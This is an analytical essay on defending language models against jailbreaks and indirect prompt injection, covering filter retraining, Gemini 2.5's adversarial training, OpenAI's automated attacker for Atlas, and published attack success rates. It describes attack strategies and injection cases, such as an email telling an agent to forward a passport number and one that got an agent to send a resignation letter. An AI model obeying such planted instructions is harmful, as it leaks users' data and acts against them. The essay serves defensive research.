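The procedure begins when a person or a slow checking program discovers that the model has answered a harmful request. Such a check may take too long to run before every reply, but it provides the error signal that a self-labelling filter lacks. In the experiments, a large language model did the checking and the researchers treated its verdicts as correct, but a real developer would miss some jailbreaks at this step.

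The developer then shows the successful prompt to a language model, which summarises the strategy and then writes a new prompt that uses it to ask for something else. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation. They generated 1,000 prompts for each strategy, spread evenly over different harmful requests, and trained the filter on these and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat. The filter was Llama Guard 2, a language model with eight billion weights.

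Finally, the researchers reset the filter's threshold, the score above which it blocks a prompt. Training shifts the scores, so they moved the threshold until the system refused the same share of the harmless training prompts as before.

At the bookshop, this method would start with the first customer who learned an ending by posing as the book's editor. The shop would ask a language model to write 1,000 messages that try the same trick on other books, then retrain the filter on them. Some of the invented customers might pose as translators or lawyers, so the filter could learn to recognize those variants before any real customer tried them. It probably wouldn't learn to recognize the quiz, which uses a different trick.

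Some of the generated prompts were poor copies. One was supposed to request instructions for a bomb but instead asked how to build an emergency warning signal from household items. The filter learned to treat such prompts as attacks too, but the training worked well overall.

### Six strategies and their altered versions

Peng and colleagues tested the method with six published attack strategies and an altered version of each.

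| Strategy | Altered version |
|---|---|
| A program rewrites the request until it works | The program also misspells or translates words and inserts random characters |
| The request is part of a table or a piece of code to complete | The request is part of a paragraph to complete |
| The user asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | The user also specifies how the reply should begin |
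| Many examples of harmful replies come before the request | There are more examples |
| A conversation moves gradually towards the forbidden subject | The user's messages are in code |
| The request is in a simple code | The request is in Morse code |

They defended three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with its own copy of the filter. They used one set of 100 harmful requests to produce the observed jailbreaks, a second to test the same strategies, and a third to test the altered versions. No request appeared in more than one set.

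After retraining on one observed example of each strategy, the filter reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions, averaged over the models. For every 1,000 attacks of each kind that would have worked before, about 4 using the same strategies and 64 using altered versions still worked. As in the bookshop example, the filter was less effective against variants, but it handled them far better than the invented chatbot did.

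The researchers compared this filter with pattern-matching rules, which block any prompt that contains a certain arrangement of characters. A language model wrote a rule for each observed or generated jailbreak and revised it up to four times if it missed the attack or blocked a harmless prompt. With one example per strategy, the rules reduced the success of the original strategies more than 15-fold. On the altered versions, the rules lost much more of their effect than the retrained filter did. One would expect this if a rule depends on exact wording. For example, a rule written to match the layout of a table will not match a request hidden in a paragraph.

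The generated prompts accounted for much of the filter's effectiveness. Without them, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on the two test sets combined, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 prompts per strategy. In the version without them, the researchers repeated the observed jailbreak until the training set was equally large, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples. The comparison of PISmith and RL-Hammer also suggested that variety matters more than the number of examples. The quality of the model that wrote the prompts mattered less. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest reduced the attack success rate by about 40%, though stronger models did not always do better than weaker ones.

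Peng and colleagues tried five methods, and every one made the system refuse more harmless WildChat prompts. The retrained filter caused the smallest increase, but the test favoured it in two ways. Its training data included harmless WildChat prompts, so it may have learned what such prompts look like, as the researchers acknowledge. The WildChat prompts had also already passed two screening programs for inappropriate content, so the test contained few harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which a filter is most likely to block by mistake.

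### Variants of known strategies

Peng and colleagues call the altered attacks "out-of-distribution", meaning they differ systematically from the training examples. By the definitions used here they are variants, because a person would still recognise them. A request in Morse code, for example, uses the same trick as one in any other simple code. The filter had seen an example of all six strategies before the test, so the 93.6% does not estimate its performance against a seventh. To measure that, the researchers could have trained the filter on five strategies and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each strategy in turn.

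Filters can do badly on strategies they weren't trained on. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), researchers tested a related filter, LlamaGuard-8B, on 100 harmful requests. It blocked 72% of them in plain form and far fewer when the researchers disguised the same requests with three kinds of jailbreak. The researchers conclude that such filters need continual updating. The first people to try a new strategy therefore have a good chance of succeeding.

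The alterations in Peng and colleagues' test were also fixed in advance, so no attacker was searching for a way past the retrained filter. In the Go experiments, retrained programs stopped the attacks they had already faced but then lost to adversaries that were trained further. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the method works might design attacks to exploit it, but they did not test this.

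### Anthropic's test on later attacks

Anthropic, where Peng worked, tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier filter (*AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, 2025). It divided the prompts by date, generated variations on the earlier half, and trained a filter on those variations. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

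Dividing the prompts by date makes the test more realistic, because the later half includes anything new the attackers thought of. However, Anthropic does not say how many new strategies that half contains, and many of the later prompts may only refine earlier attempts. The attackers also wrote all the prompts before the new filter existed, so they could not adapt to it. The rate would probably have been higher than 0.53% if they had kept trying.

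Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, though deploying the new filter could take days. Anthropic often expects to respond within one to ten days to a flaw that needs only an adjusted filter. Responding to an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months. The retrained filter also blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9% before retraining. Anthropic thinks training on more harmless biology questions would probably correct this.

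Anthropic also expects repeated repairs to help against unfamiliar jailbreaks. It cites an earlier experiment on its filters, in which training against one category of jailbreak could also protect against categories left out of training. But it expects some new methods to get around these defences entirely.

### When the first success does the harm

Suppose that new jailbreaks appear at an average rate of λ per day. The first successful use of each one causes harm *H*, and later uses cause harm *h* per day until the developer blocks it after *T* days. The expected harm per day is then

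$$\lambda\,(H + hT)$$

Rapid response makes *T* smaller, but even an immediate response would leave λ*H*, which depends on how often new jailbreaks appear and how much harm each does the first time. At the bookshop, *H* is usually one spoiled novel, and most of the harm comes from customers who copy the trick. But if the first customer prints the ending in a newspaper, retraining the filter the next day prevents very little of the harm.

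Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response alone may be inadequate if "a single malicious output can directly cause substantial harm". Rapid response is more suitable when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers to do serious damage. It is also more suitable if people tend to try a new jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for something dangerous.

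The developer also has to discover the jailbreak before malicious people exploit it. This is more likely if most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use the same strategies as the malicious ones. Companies pay people to report jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2025, and OpenAI (2026) raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards.

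Anthropic uses rapid response against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where even one success might seem too many. It argues that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for only a few days would be of limited use. It acknowledges that someone might instead get a plan quickly and carry it out without further help, and that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance. The case for responding after a jailbreak is found therefore depends on an assumption about how people would build such weapons, which testing the filter cannot confirm.

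Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. A simple model shows how this depends on response time. If jailbreaks appear at random and each one works for *T* days, the share of days on which at least one is available is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

If each jailbreak works for ten days and at least one works on one day in ten, a new jailbreak appears about every 95 days. If new jailbreaks appear just as often but each works for only one day, the share of days with a working jailbreak falls to about 1%. These figures illustrate the model and are not measurements. *T* also includes the time before anyone notices the jailbreak, which is hard to know if its finder keeps it secret.

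Developers also try to make new jailbreaks rarer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later filter system that people attacked for more than 1,700 hours. None of them found a universal jailbreak that reliably drew highly detailed answers to all the weapons questions in the test. Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response as an alternative to seeking perfect resistance to jailbreaks, but Anthropic uses it alongside filters that are already hard to break.

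In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is when used for cyberattacks. Reviewers can raise the rating if one output is severe enough by itself (*H* is large), such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. They can also raise it if no repair is likely soon (*T* is large).

### Repairs to deployed models

Anthropic had to repair a deployed filter in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Three days after the model's release, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique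 in more than 99% of cases and restored access on July 1.

That figure is close to the 99.6% in Peng and colleagues' experiment and has a similar limit, since it covers only the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic gives no figure for variants. The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic does not say how many. The case was a mild test of responding to a jailbreak after the fact, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

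Some of the extra blocking may be temporary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes later changes to a different filter for the same model. After those changes, that filter blocks many fewer harmless biology requests than it did at launch.

OpenAI follows a similar procedure. It reproduces each reported jailbreak, repairs the weakness and tests again (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it also checked that its defences still covered all the jailbreaks from earlier testing, and it began a new round of attacks (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The check on old jailbreaks measures how well the repairs last, but only new attacks can reveal variants or new kinds of failure.

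It is unclear whether repeated repairs make the next jailbreak harder to find. From May to August 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that by the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many warnings. In ordinary use, those warnings could have led OpenAI to ban the attacker.

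Later results on cyberattacks are less encouraging. AISI needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar methods. If so, expert attackers can still find variants that work after a fix, and a test with six prepared alterations could easily miss them. The biology and cyberattack results come from different models and safeguards, so they do not show a trend.

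ailabwatch, in *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety tests, raises a related problem. Testers found vulnerabilities and OpenAI fixed them, so nobody outside the company could tell how hard it would be to find another. The same uncertainty remained for GPT-5.5. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. A developer could reduce this uncertainty by having skilled testers attack the system again after each repair, then publishing how long they took and whether they used a variant or a new kind of attack.

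## Gemini 2.5 trained against prompt injection

Peng and colleagues tested their filter on alterations they had prepared in advance. Google DeepMind tested its language model Gemini 2.5 with old attacks made for the previous model and with adaptive attacks made for the new one. Shi and colleagues report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that most of the old attacks stopped working, but the adaptive ones often succeeded.

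### An email that asks for a passport number

In the main test described in Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), an agent can summarise a user's latest emails and send emails for them. Earlier in the conversation, the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the agent to forward the number to the attacker's address. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads those instructions along with the rest of the email.

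The agent should only summarise the email, and the attack succeeds if it sends the number. The attacker doesn't know what a user has said, so the same planted text, called a trigger, has to work in many conversations. Google had Gemini write these conversations and scored each attack on 500 that the attacker had not used to develop it.

Three programs searched for triggers:

- Actor Critic uses a language model to write a trigger. The target model returns a score for how likely the trigger is to work, and the attacking model uses the score to revise it.
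- Beam Search starts with a plain request for the private information and adds random fragments of text, keeping those that raise the same score.
- Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, invents situations such as role-playing games. It sees only the target's written replies.

The first two programs use scores that an outsider would not normally have, so TAP is the closest of the three to what a real attacker could do.

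### Building the training examples

Shi and colleagues started with a varied set of situations in which an agent uses tools to carry out a user's request. They ran automated attacks in these situations and collected injections that worked. As in ordinary adversarial training, they paired each injection with the response the agent should have given and trained Gemini on the pairs.

The corrected response carries out the user's request and ignores the planted instruction. Training on refusals would have been simpler, but it could have caused the kind of over-refusal that He and colleagues reported. According to Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), the training did not significantly affect performance on normal tasks.

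The researchers also kept some tools out of the training. If the model had only learned to distrust the output of particular tools, the training would not have helped when an injection arrived through another one. But the same programs produced both the training attacks and the test attacks, so the tests show how well the model resists new triggers from familiar attackers, not how it would fare against an attacker that searches in a different way.

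### Old triggers and fresh ones

The first test used 1,799 triggers made to attack Gemini 2.0, the previous model. They succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. Judged by this test alone, training removed four-fifths of successful attacks.

For the second test, the researchers ran the attack programs again, against Gemini 2.5 itself. The best trigger for the email scenario worked in 53.6% of conversations, and the best one for a calendar scenario worked in 94.6%. The random-text attack worked in only 4.2% of the email conversations and none of the calendar ones.

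The gap between 18% and 94.6% exaggerates the advantage of a fresh attack, because the two figures measure different things. Let $q_i$ be the share of conversations in which trigger *i* works. The test on old triggers gives an average over all *n* of them, while the test on fresh triggers gives the success rate of the best one:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \;\le\; \max_i\, q_i$$

Suppose nine triggers each work in 10% of conversations and a tenth works in 90%. Their average is 18%, but an attacker who knows which one is best will succeed 90% of the time. The old set could therefore have contained a trigger that still worked well against Gemini 2.5. Measuring the advantage of fresh attacks would require either the best old trigger's success rate against the new model or the average for all the fresh triggers.

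Training may also account for only part of the fall from 92% to 18%. The attack programs had fitted the old triggers to Gemini 2.0, and a trigger fitted to one model often fails on another for reasons unrelated to defences. A fair control would be a copy of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training. If the old triggers had succeeded 60% of the time against that copy, for instance, the training would account for 42 of the 74 percentage points.

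### The results for six models

The second test avoids this problem because the researchers developed new triggers for each model they compared. Google's technical report gives the email results for four models and their changes from two older ones, so the older models' rates can be calculated. The model types, from smallest to largest, are Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro. Only the two 2.5 models had the adversarial training.

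| Attack | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.2% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search (random text) | 84.4% | 75.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 64.8% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |
| Most successful of the three | 96.2% | 75.4% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 99.4% | 63.8% |

Every attack succeeded less often against 2.5 Flash than against 2.0 Flash, and less often against 2.5 Pro than against 1.5 Pro. Chance differences among the 500 conversations would usually move a success rate near 50% by no more than four or five points. The drops are much larger, although chance also affects which triggers a search finds.

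Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of 47% across three attacks in each of two scenarios. This is a drop of about 47 percentage points in the success rate, not a 47% drop in the number of successful attacks. In the email scenario, for example, the average success rate against the Flash models fell from 77.9% to 32.9%, a drop of 45 percentage points, which means 58% fewer attacks succeeded.

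An average over attack methods is also of limited use for judging security, because an attacker can choose the method that works best. In the email scenario, the best attack's success rate against Flash fell from 98.4% to 53.6%. In the calendar scenario, it was still 94.6% after training, so it can have fallen by at most 5.4 points. An attacker who could run all three programs would have found the calendar agent almost as easy to attack as before.

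The training did not reliably remove attacks that use random text. These attacks still succeeded 63.8% of the time against 2.5 Pro. The other trained model's results look more like the removal of a hum. All these triggers start from the same plain request, and that model may have learned to ignore the request whatever follows it. Google does not explain why the two models differ so much.

Even the 0% in the calendar scenario could mean either that no random text works or that the search failed to find text that does. Beam Search improves a trigger by keeping additions that raise the model's score. If training makes the score almost zero for every trigger Beam Search tries, it has little to guide it and could miss a trigger that works.

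In the bookshop example's terms, the old triggers are recurring failures, and most of the fresh ones are probably variants, since they come from the same programs. TAP could also have produced a new class of attack, because it can write almost anything. The success rates don't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Whether better models are easier to hijack

Google's explanation for the attacks that still work is that a more capable model is better at following instructions, including those planted by an attacker. Google first gives this explanation for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where TAP's success rate rose by 16.2 points over the previous version. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the improved model could also respond better to elaborate situations like those TAP generates. The report attributes Flash-Lite's lower rates for Actor Critic and TAP to its more limited abilities, not to better resistance.

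Older experiments fit this account. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) reports tests from 2022 in which injections succeeded against GPT-3 in 24.28% of cases and against the much smaller GPT-2 in 7.85%. This kind of attack works only if the model can follow the planted instruction, and GPT-2 often wrote something related to the instruction without carrying it out.

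Google also reports that 2.5 Pro, the more capable model, resisted attacks less well than 2.5 Flash. This is true for Actor Critic and random text, but TAP succeeded less often against Pro (30.8%) than against Flash (53.6%). Google's explanation was about TAP, so it would lead us to expect Pro to do worse than Flash against that attack.

In tests of other models, larger models were sometimes less vulnerable than smaller ones and sometimes more. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), planted instructions worked on small models 4.2% of the time and on large ones 1.2%. *INFUSE* (2026) found a higher rate for GPT-5 than for either the smaller GPT-5-Nano or the newer GPT-5.4. Two abilities may explain these results. Most injections work only if the model can follow complicated instructions, but a model that can tell whose instructions to follow is better able to resist them. The second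 ability could improve with capability, training or both. The success rate would then rise or fall depending on which ability improved more.

A public competition offers some evidence that training matters more than general ability. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to attack 13 models. To succeed, an injection usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its reply to the user. Models that did better on a test of difficult science questions were slightly less vulnerable, but the correlation (−0.31) was weak enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and how its developer trained it matter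 more than its general ability.

That 8.5% was the highest rate in the competition, even though Google had trained Gemini 2.5 Pro to resist injections. People succeeded at least once in all 37 scenarios counted in the results. The 8.5% looks low next to the rates in Google's test because it counts every attempt, including failed drafts, while Google counted only the best trigger. The competition also used human attackers, who could try tricks that Google's attack programs never tried. But the competition didn't include an untrained copy of Gemini for comparison, so the training may still have helped considerably.

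### What the comparison cannot separate

Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 differ in many ways besides the adversarial training. To isolate its effect, Google would have needed to test each model with and without it:

| | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | tested | no result |
| Gemini 2.5 | no result | tested |

The 44.8-point fall in TAP's success rate against Flash in the email scenario combines the effects of the training and the model's other improvements. If the other improvements alone would have raised the rate by 1 point, to 99.4%, the training lowered it by 45.8 points. If they would have lowered it by 20 points, the training lowered it by only another 24.8. Google's explanation assumes that greater capability makes the model more vulnerable, but nobody can check this without a result for a version of Gemini 2.5 that didn't get the training.

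The change from Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash gives some idea of how much attack success rates can move without this training. Actor Critic's success rate fell by 28.2 points and random text's by 17.2, while TAP's rose by 16.2. From 2.0 to 2.5, with the training added, Actor Critic's rate fell by 27.2 points, almost the same as before. Random text's fell by 63 points and TAP's by 44.8, both much more than any fall from 1.5 to 2.0. The training therefore probably made Flash substantially more resistant to those two attacks, but the evidence that it helped against Actor Critic is much weaker.

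A developer could run an experiment that fills in all four cells without training a second full-sized model from scratch. Adversarial training comes after a model has learned most of its abilities, so the developer could keep a copy from just before that stage and attack both versions.

### Adding a warning to the prompt

A developer can also use the prompt to warn the model not to follow instructions that appear in the material it reads. This requires no training. Shi and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with such a warning, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with both the warning and the adversarial training.

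The combination therefore did better than the warning on the older model by 4.6 points. This gain is much smaller than the fall from 92% to 18% because the warning already stopped most of the attacks. As in the other comparisons, greater capability might explain the gain, since a newer model might follow a warning more reliably even without the training.

The 6.2% also needs caution because Shi and colleagues do not say whether they developed new attacks against the trained model with the warning in place. An attacker who knows about the warning can write a trigger to overcome it, for instance by presenting the planted request as something the user has already approved. Google DeepMind reports that two other defences that leave the model unchanged became much less effective once attacks adapted to them. One, Spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's words.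 The other, self-reflection, asks the model to check its own behaviour.

Google does not consider any model completely immune, so it says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. It combines the training with programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, and with limits on the surrounding system. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), published almost a year after the Gemini study, described prompt injection as a problem that developers cannot simply solve and leave behind. A limit on the system can work even when the model follows a planted instruction. For example, if the email agent needed the user's approval before writing to an unfamiliar address, a successful trigger would not expose the passport number unless the user agreed.

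## Agents of 2025 and 2026 and the attackers used to train and test them

Google collected prompt injections that worked, trained Gemini to ignore them and then attacked the new model. OpenAI repeats these steps continuously for the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. The agent reads pages, clicks and types for the user, so it can come across planted instructions in any web page, email or shared document. The browser company Brave has warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to such attacks (Fortune, 2025).

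### The Atlas loop

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker built from a language model and trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many outputs, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The attacker's reward depends on whether its injections get the agent to carry out a harmful task. Such a task can take tens or even hundreds of steps, and the attacker may learn only at the end whether it succeeded. Reinforcement learning suits such tasks because it needs only a score for the result, not an example of a good injection.

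The attacker can test a draft before committing to it by sending it to a simulator. The simulator predicts how the agent would respond to the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and can repeat the process several times. OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning, so an outside attacker has less information to work with.

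In one example, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it found the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, concentrating on attacks that currently work. It also uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model, and it can add techniques it sees real attackers using. By December 2025, all Atlas users had a version of the agent trained this way.

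The loop is meant to find new kinds of failure before outsiders do, so that they are already known when somebody tries them. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. One discovery, which OpenAI calls a new class of attacks, prompted the December update. OpenAI does not explain what made the class new, so others might call it a variant of a known one.

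### Finding what outsiders will find

Suppose the bookshop pays somebody to spend each night trying to trick its chatbot. The tester might invent fifty new tricks a month, but what matters is how many of the tricks that customers later think of are among them. Let *c* be the share of *U*, the failures of kinds nobody had yet seen, that comes from kinds the tester finds first. Let ρ be the share of those failures that still happen after training. The loop then reduces *U* to

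$$U\,\big[1 - c\,(1-\rho)\big]$$

If *c* is 60% and ρ is 10%, 46% of these failures remain. Perfect training would still leave 40%, because the tester never found those kinds of failure. Similarly, the coherence limit in acoustics means that an early measurement can be used to cancel only the part of the noise that is correlated with it.

OpenAI has not published either quantity for Atlas. Its automated attacker found strategies that the human testers did not, which shows that they search differently, so people may also find strategies that the automated attacker misses. Automated attackers also tend to repeat what already works, as PISmith and most of the Go adversaries did.

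OpenAI expects the loop to make attacks harder and more expensive, but it considers prompt injection, like online scams, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its announcement gives no attack success rates before and after the training. According to Tech Digest, an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the new protections had measurably reduced successful injections.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

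OpenAI did publish figures for a later model in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests, released with the model. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker as part of an approach it calls GPT-Red, and its injection tests come from the same approach. In these tests, the share of indirect injections that failed rose from 96.23%, apparently for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, to 99.79% for Astra, so the share that succeeded fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

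Astra improved less on attacks from another source. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, selected 1,810 injections from its attack competitions in early 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold fall. The two tests count successes differently, but this explains little of the difference in improvement. If attempts were independent, the Gray Swan figures would correspond to 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, only a 3.5-fold fall. Safeguards may account for part of that fall, since Gray Swan tested Astra with them switched on.

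Astra thus gained much more resistance to the kind of attacker OpenAI trains with than to the competition's attacks. We would expect this if training works best on known kinds of attack and their close variants. Another possible reason is that the competition's attacks are harder to resist because Gray Swan chose them carefully.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests give some evidence of wider protection. In one test, Astra refused most of a fixed set of prompts, half of which were written by an attacker that had supplied no training data. Earlier models did worse, but OpenAI points out that the attackers had designed the prompts to break earlier models, so the comparison favours Astra, just as old triggers favoured Gemini 2.5.

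Another test uses attackers that converse with the model and adapt to its replies. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained with. Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. This is the best evidence in the card that training protects against more than the attacks it used, although a new attacker may still use some of the same methods as the training attackers.

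### The same attacks on models from two companies

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 used a smaller set of Gray Swan attacks, with 1,130 injections in 28 scenarios. The set is based on new rounds of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Gray Swan and its partners chose attacks that worked on several models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds.

| Model | In one attempt | Within 15 attempts |
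|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 20.8% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other developers' models in their public versions, which may include safeguards. This difference does not seem to favour Anthropic. However, Anthropic and other developers helped build the benchmark, so they knew what kinds of scenario it would contain.

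GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% looks much worse than its score of about 96% in OpenAI's own test mostly because of the number of attempts. In a single attempt, attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time in one test and 3.77% in the other. The Gray Swan rate hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's 27.0% for Sol comes from the larger set, which includes attacks from April 2026. Newer attacks may be harder to resist, though the two tests may have used different settings.

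A model's results on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. Mythos 5 did almost as well as Opus 5 on the Gray Swan attacks, but in Anthropic's browser test, without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, compared with 3.7% against Opus 5. Sonnet 5 did worse than both on the Gray Swan attacks but better than both in the browser test, where 0.93% of attempts succeeded.

### Anthropic's browser, coding and computer tests

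Anthropic introduced that browser test in the system card for Opus 4.8 because attacks in its previous one almost never worked anymore. Professional testers looked for new attacks in more complex web environments and adapted the attacks to Opus 4.7. Anthropic kept the resulting 129 scenarios out of training and ran ten attempts per scenario against every model.

Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, for coding tasks and for tasks in which the agent operates a computer's screen directly. Shade had 200 attempts in each scenario. The results below are for models that reason before acting and run without safeguards unless stated otherwise.

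| Test | Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Successful attempts | 40.0% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| | Scenarios with a success | 101 of 129 | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 |
| Browser with safeguards | Successful attempts | 4.2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| | Scenarios with a success | 16 of 129 | 5 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Coding | Successful attempts | 2.3% | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| | Scenarios with a success | 24 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
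| Computer use | Successful attempts | 0.5% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| | Scenarios with a success | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

Opus 5 resisted attacks far better than Opus 4.8 in all three settings, but attacks in coding and computer use had succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 4.7. Anthropic accepted this because Opus 4.8 was less likely to mistake harmless content for an injection, which it considered a better balance. In computer use, Opus 5 only matched Opus 4.7.

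In coding, the share of successful attempts fell by 92% from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, while the number of scenarios in which some attack worked fell from 23 to 13. Attacks on Opus 5 rarely work, but an attacker allowed 200 attempts still succeeds at least once in about a third of the scenarios.

The browser test, in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded, attracted the most attention. The Decoder reported it under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But Anthropic got this result with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards, which checks incoming material and separately blocks dangerous outgoing actions. With auto mode on, only about one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8, and none did against Mythos 5. The result is good news for users, but it is mostly due to the safeguards, since models that were much easier to hijack without them did almost as well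 with them.

The attackers in these tests, which Anthropic calls adaptive, had mostly adapted to older models. The testers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, and Gray Swan trained the coding attacker on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. The attacks are therefore closer to a fixed set when used against Opus 5. Anthropic warns that they may miss weaknesses specific to newer models.

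In the coding test, a success rate of zero meant only that the earlier attacker could not find a way in. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 in this test had failed every time, even with 200 attempts. Shade then could not break Anthropic's latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version, which broke Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios.

In other ways the tests are easier for the attacker than real life. Shade practised on the same scenarios Anthropic used for the test, whereas a real attacker usually does not know exactly what the agent will be doing. A real attacker who made hundreds of attempts would also be more likely to be caught.

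Live human attackers would be a better test. For Opus 4.8, Gray Swan ran a one-week competition in which experts attacked several models in 12 scenarios without knowing which model they faced. Opus 4.8 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and ahead of comparable models from other companies. Anthropic was still setting up a similar competition for Opus 5 when it published the card.

### Jailbreaks across 7,826 harmful requests

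The tests so far mostly concern injections, and the models' developers ran or commissioned many of them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is an outside study of jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. It first appeared in June 2026 with results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Franco later added Fable 5.1. The study uses 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud to cyberattacks.

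An uncensored language model wrote the attacks. Five other models, each from a different company, judged the replies that an initial scorer had flagged. Franco counted a reply as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five judged it harmful.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and standard role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | |
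| A single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% | |
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The results for repeated rewriting cover only some of the subjects. The rate for TAP, the tree search method that Google also used against Gemini, counts a whole search as one attempt. A search can include many prompts, so the table overstates TAP's advantage over a fixed disguise. But TAP still did far better than the six disguises together, which would have worked for only 1.0% of requests with Opus 4.8 and 0.2% with Fable 5 even if every success had involved a different request.

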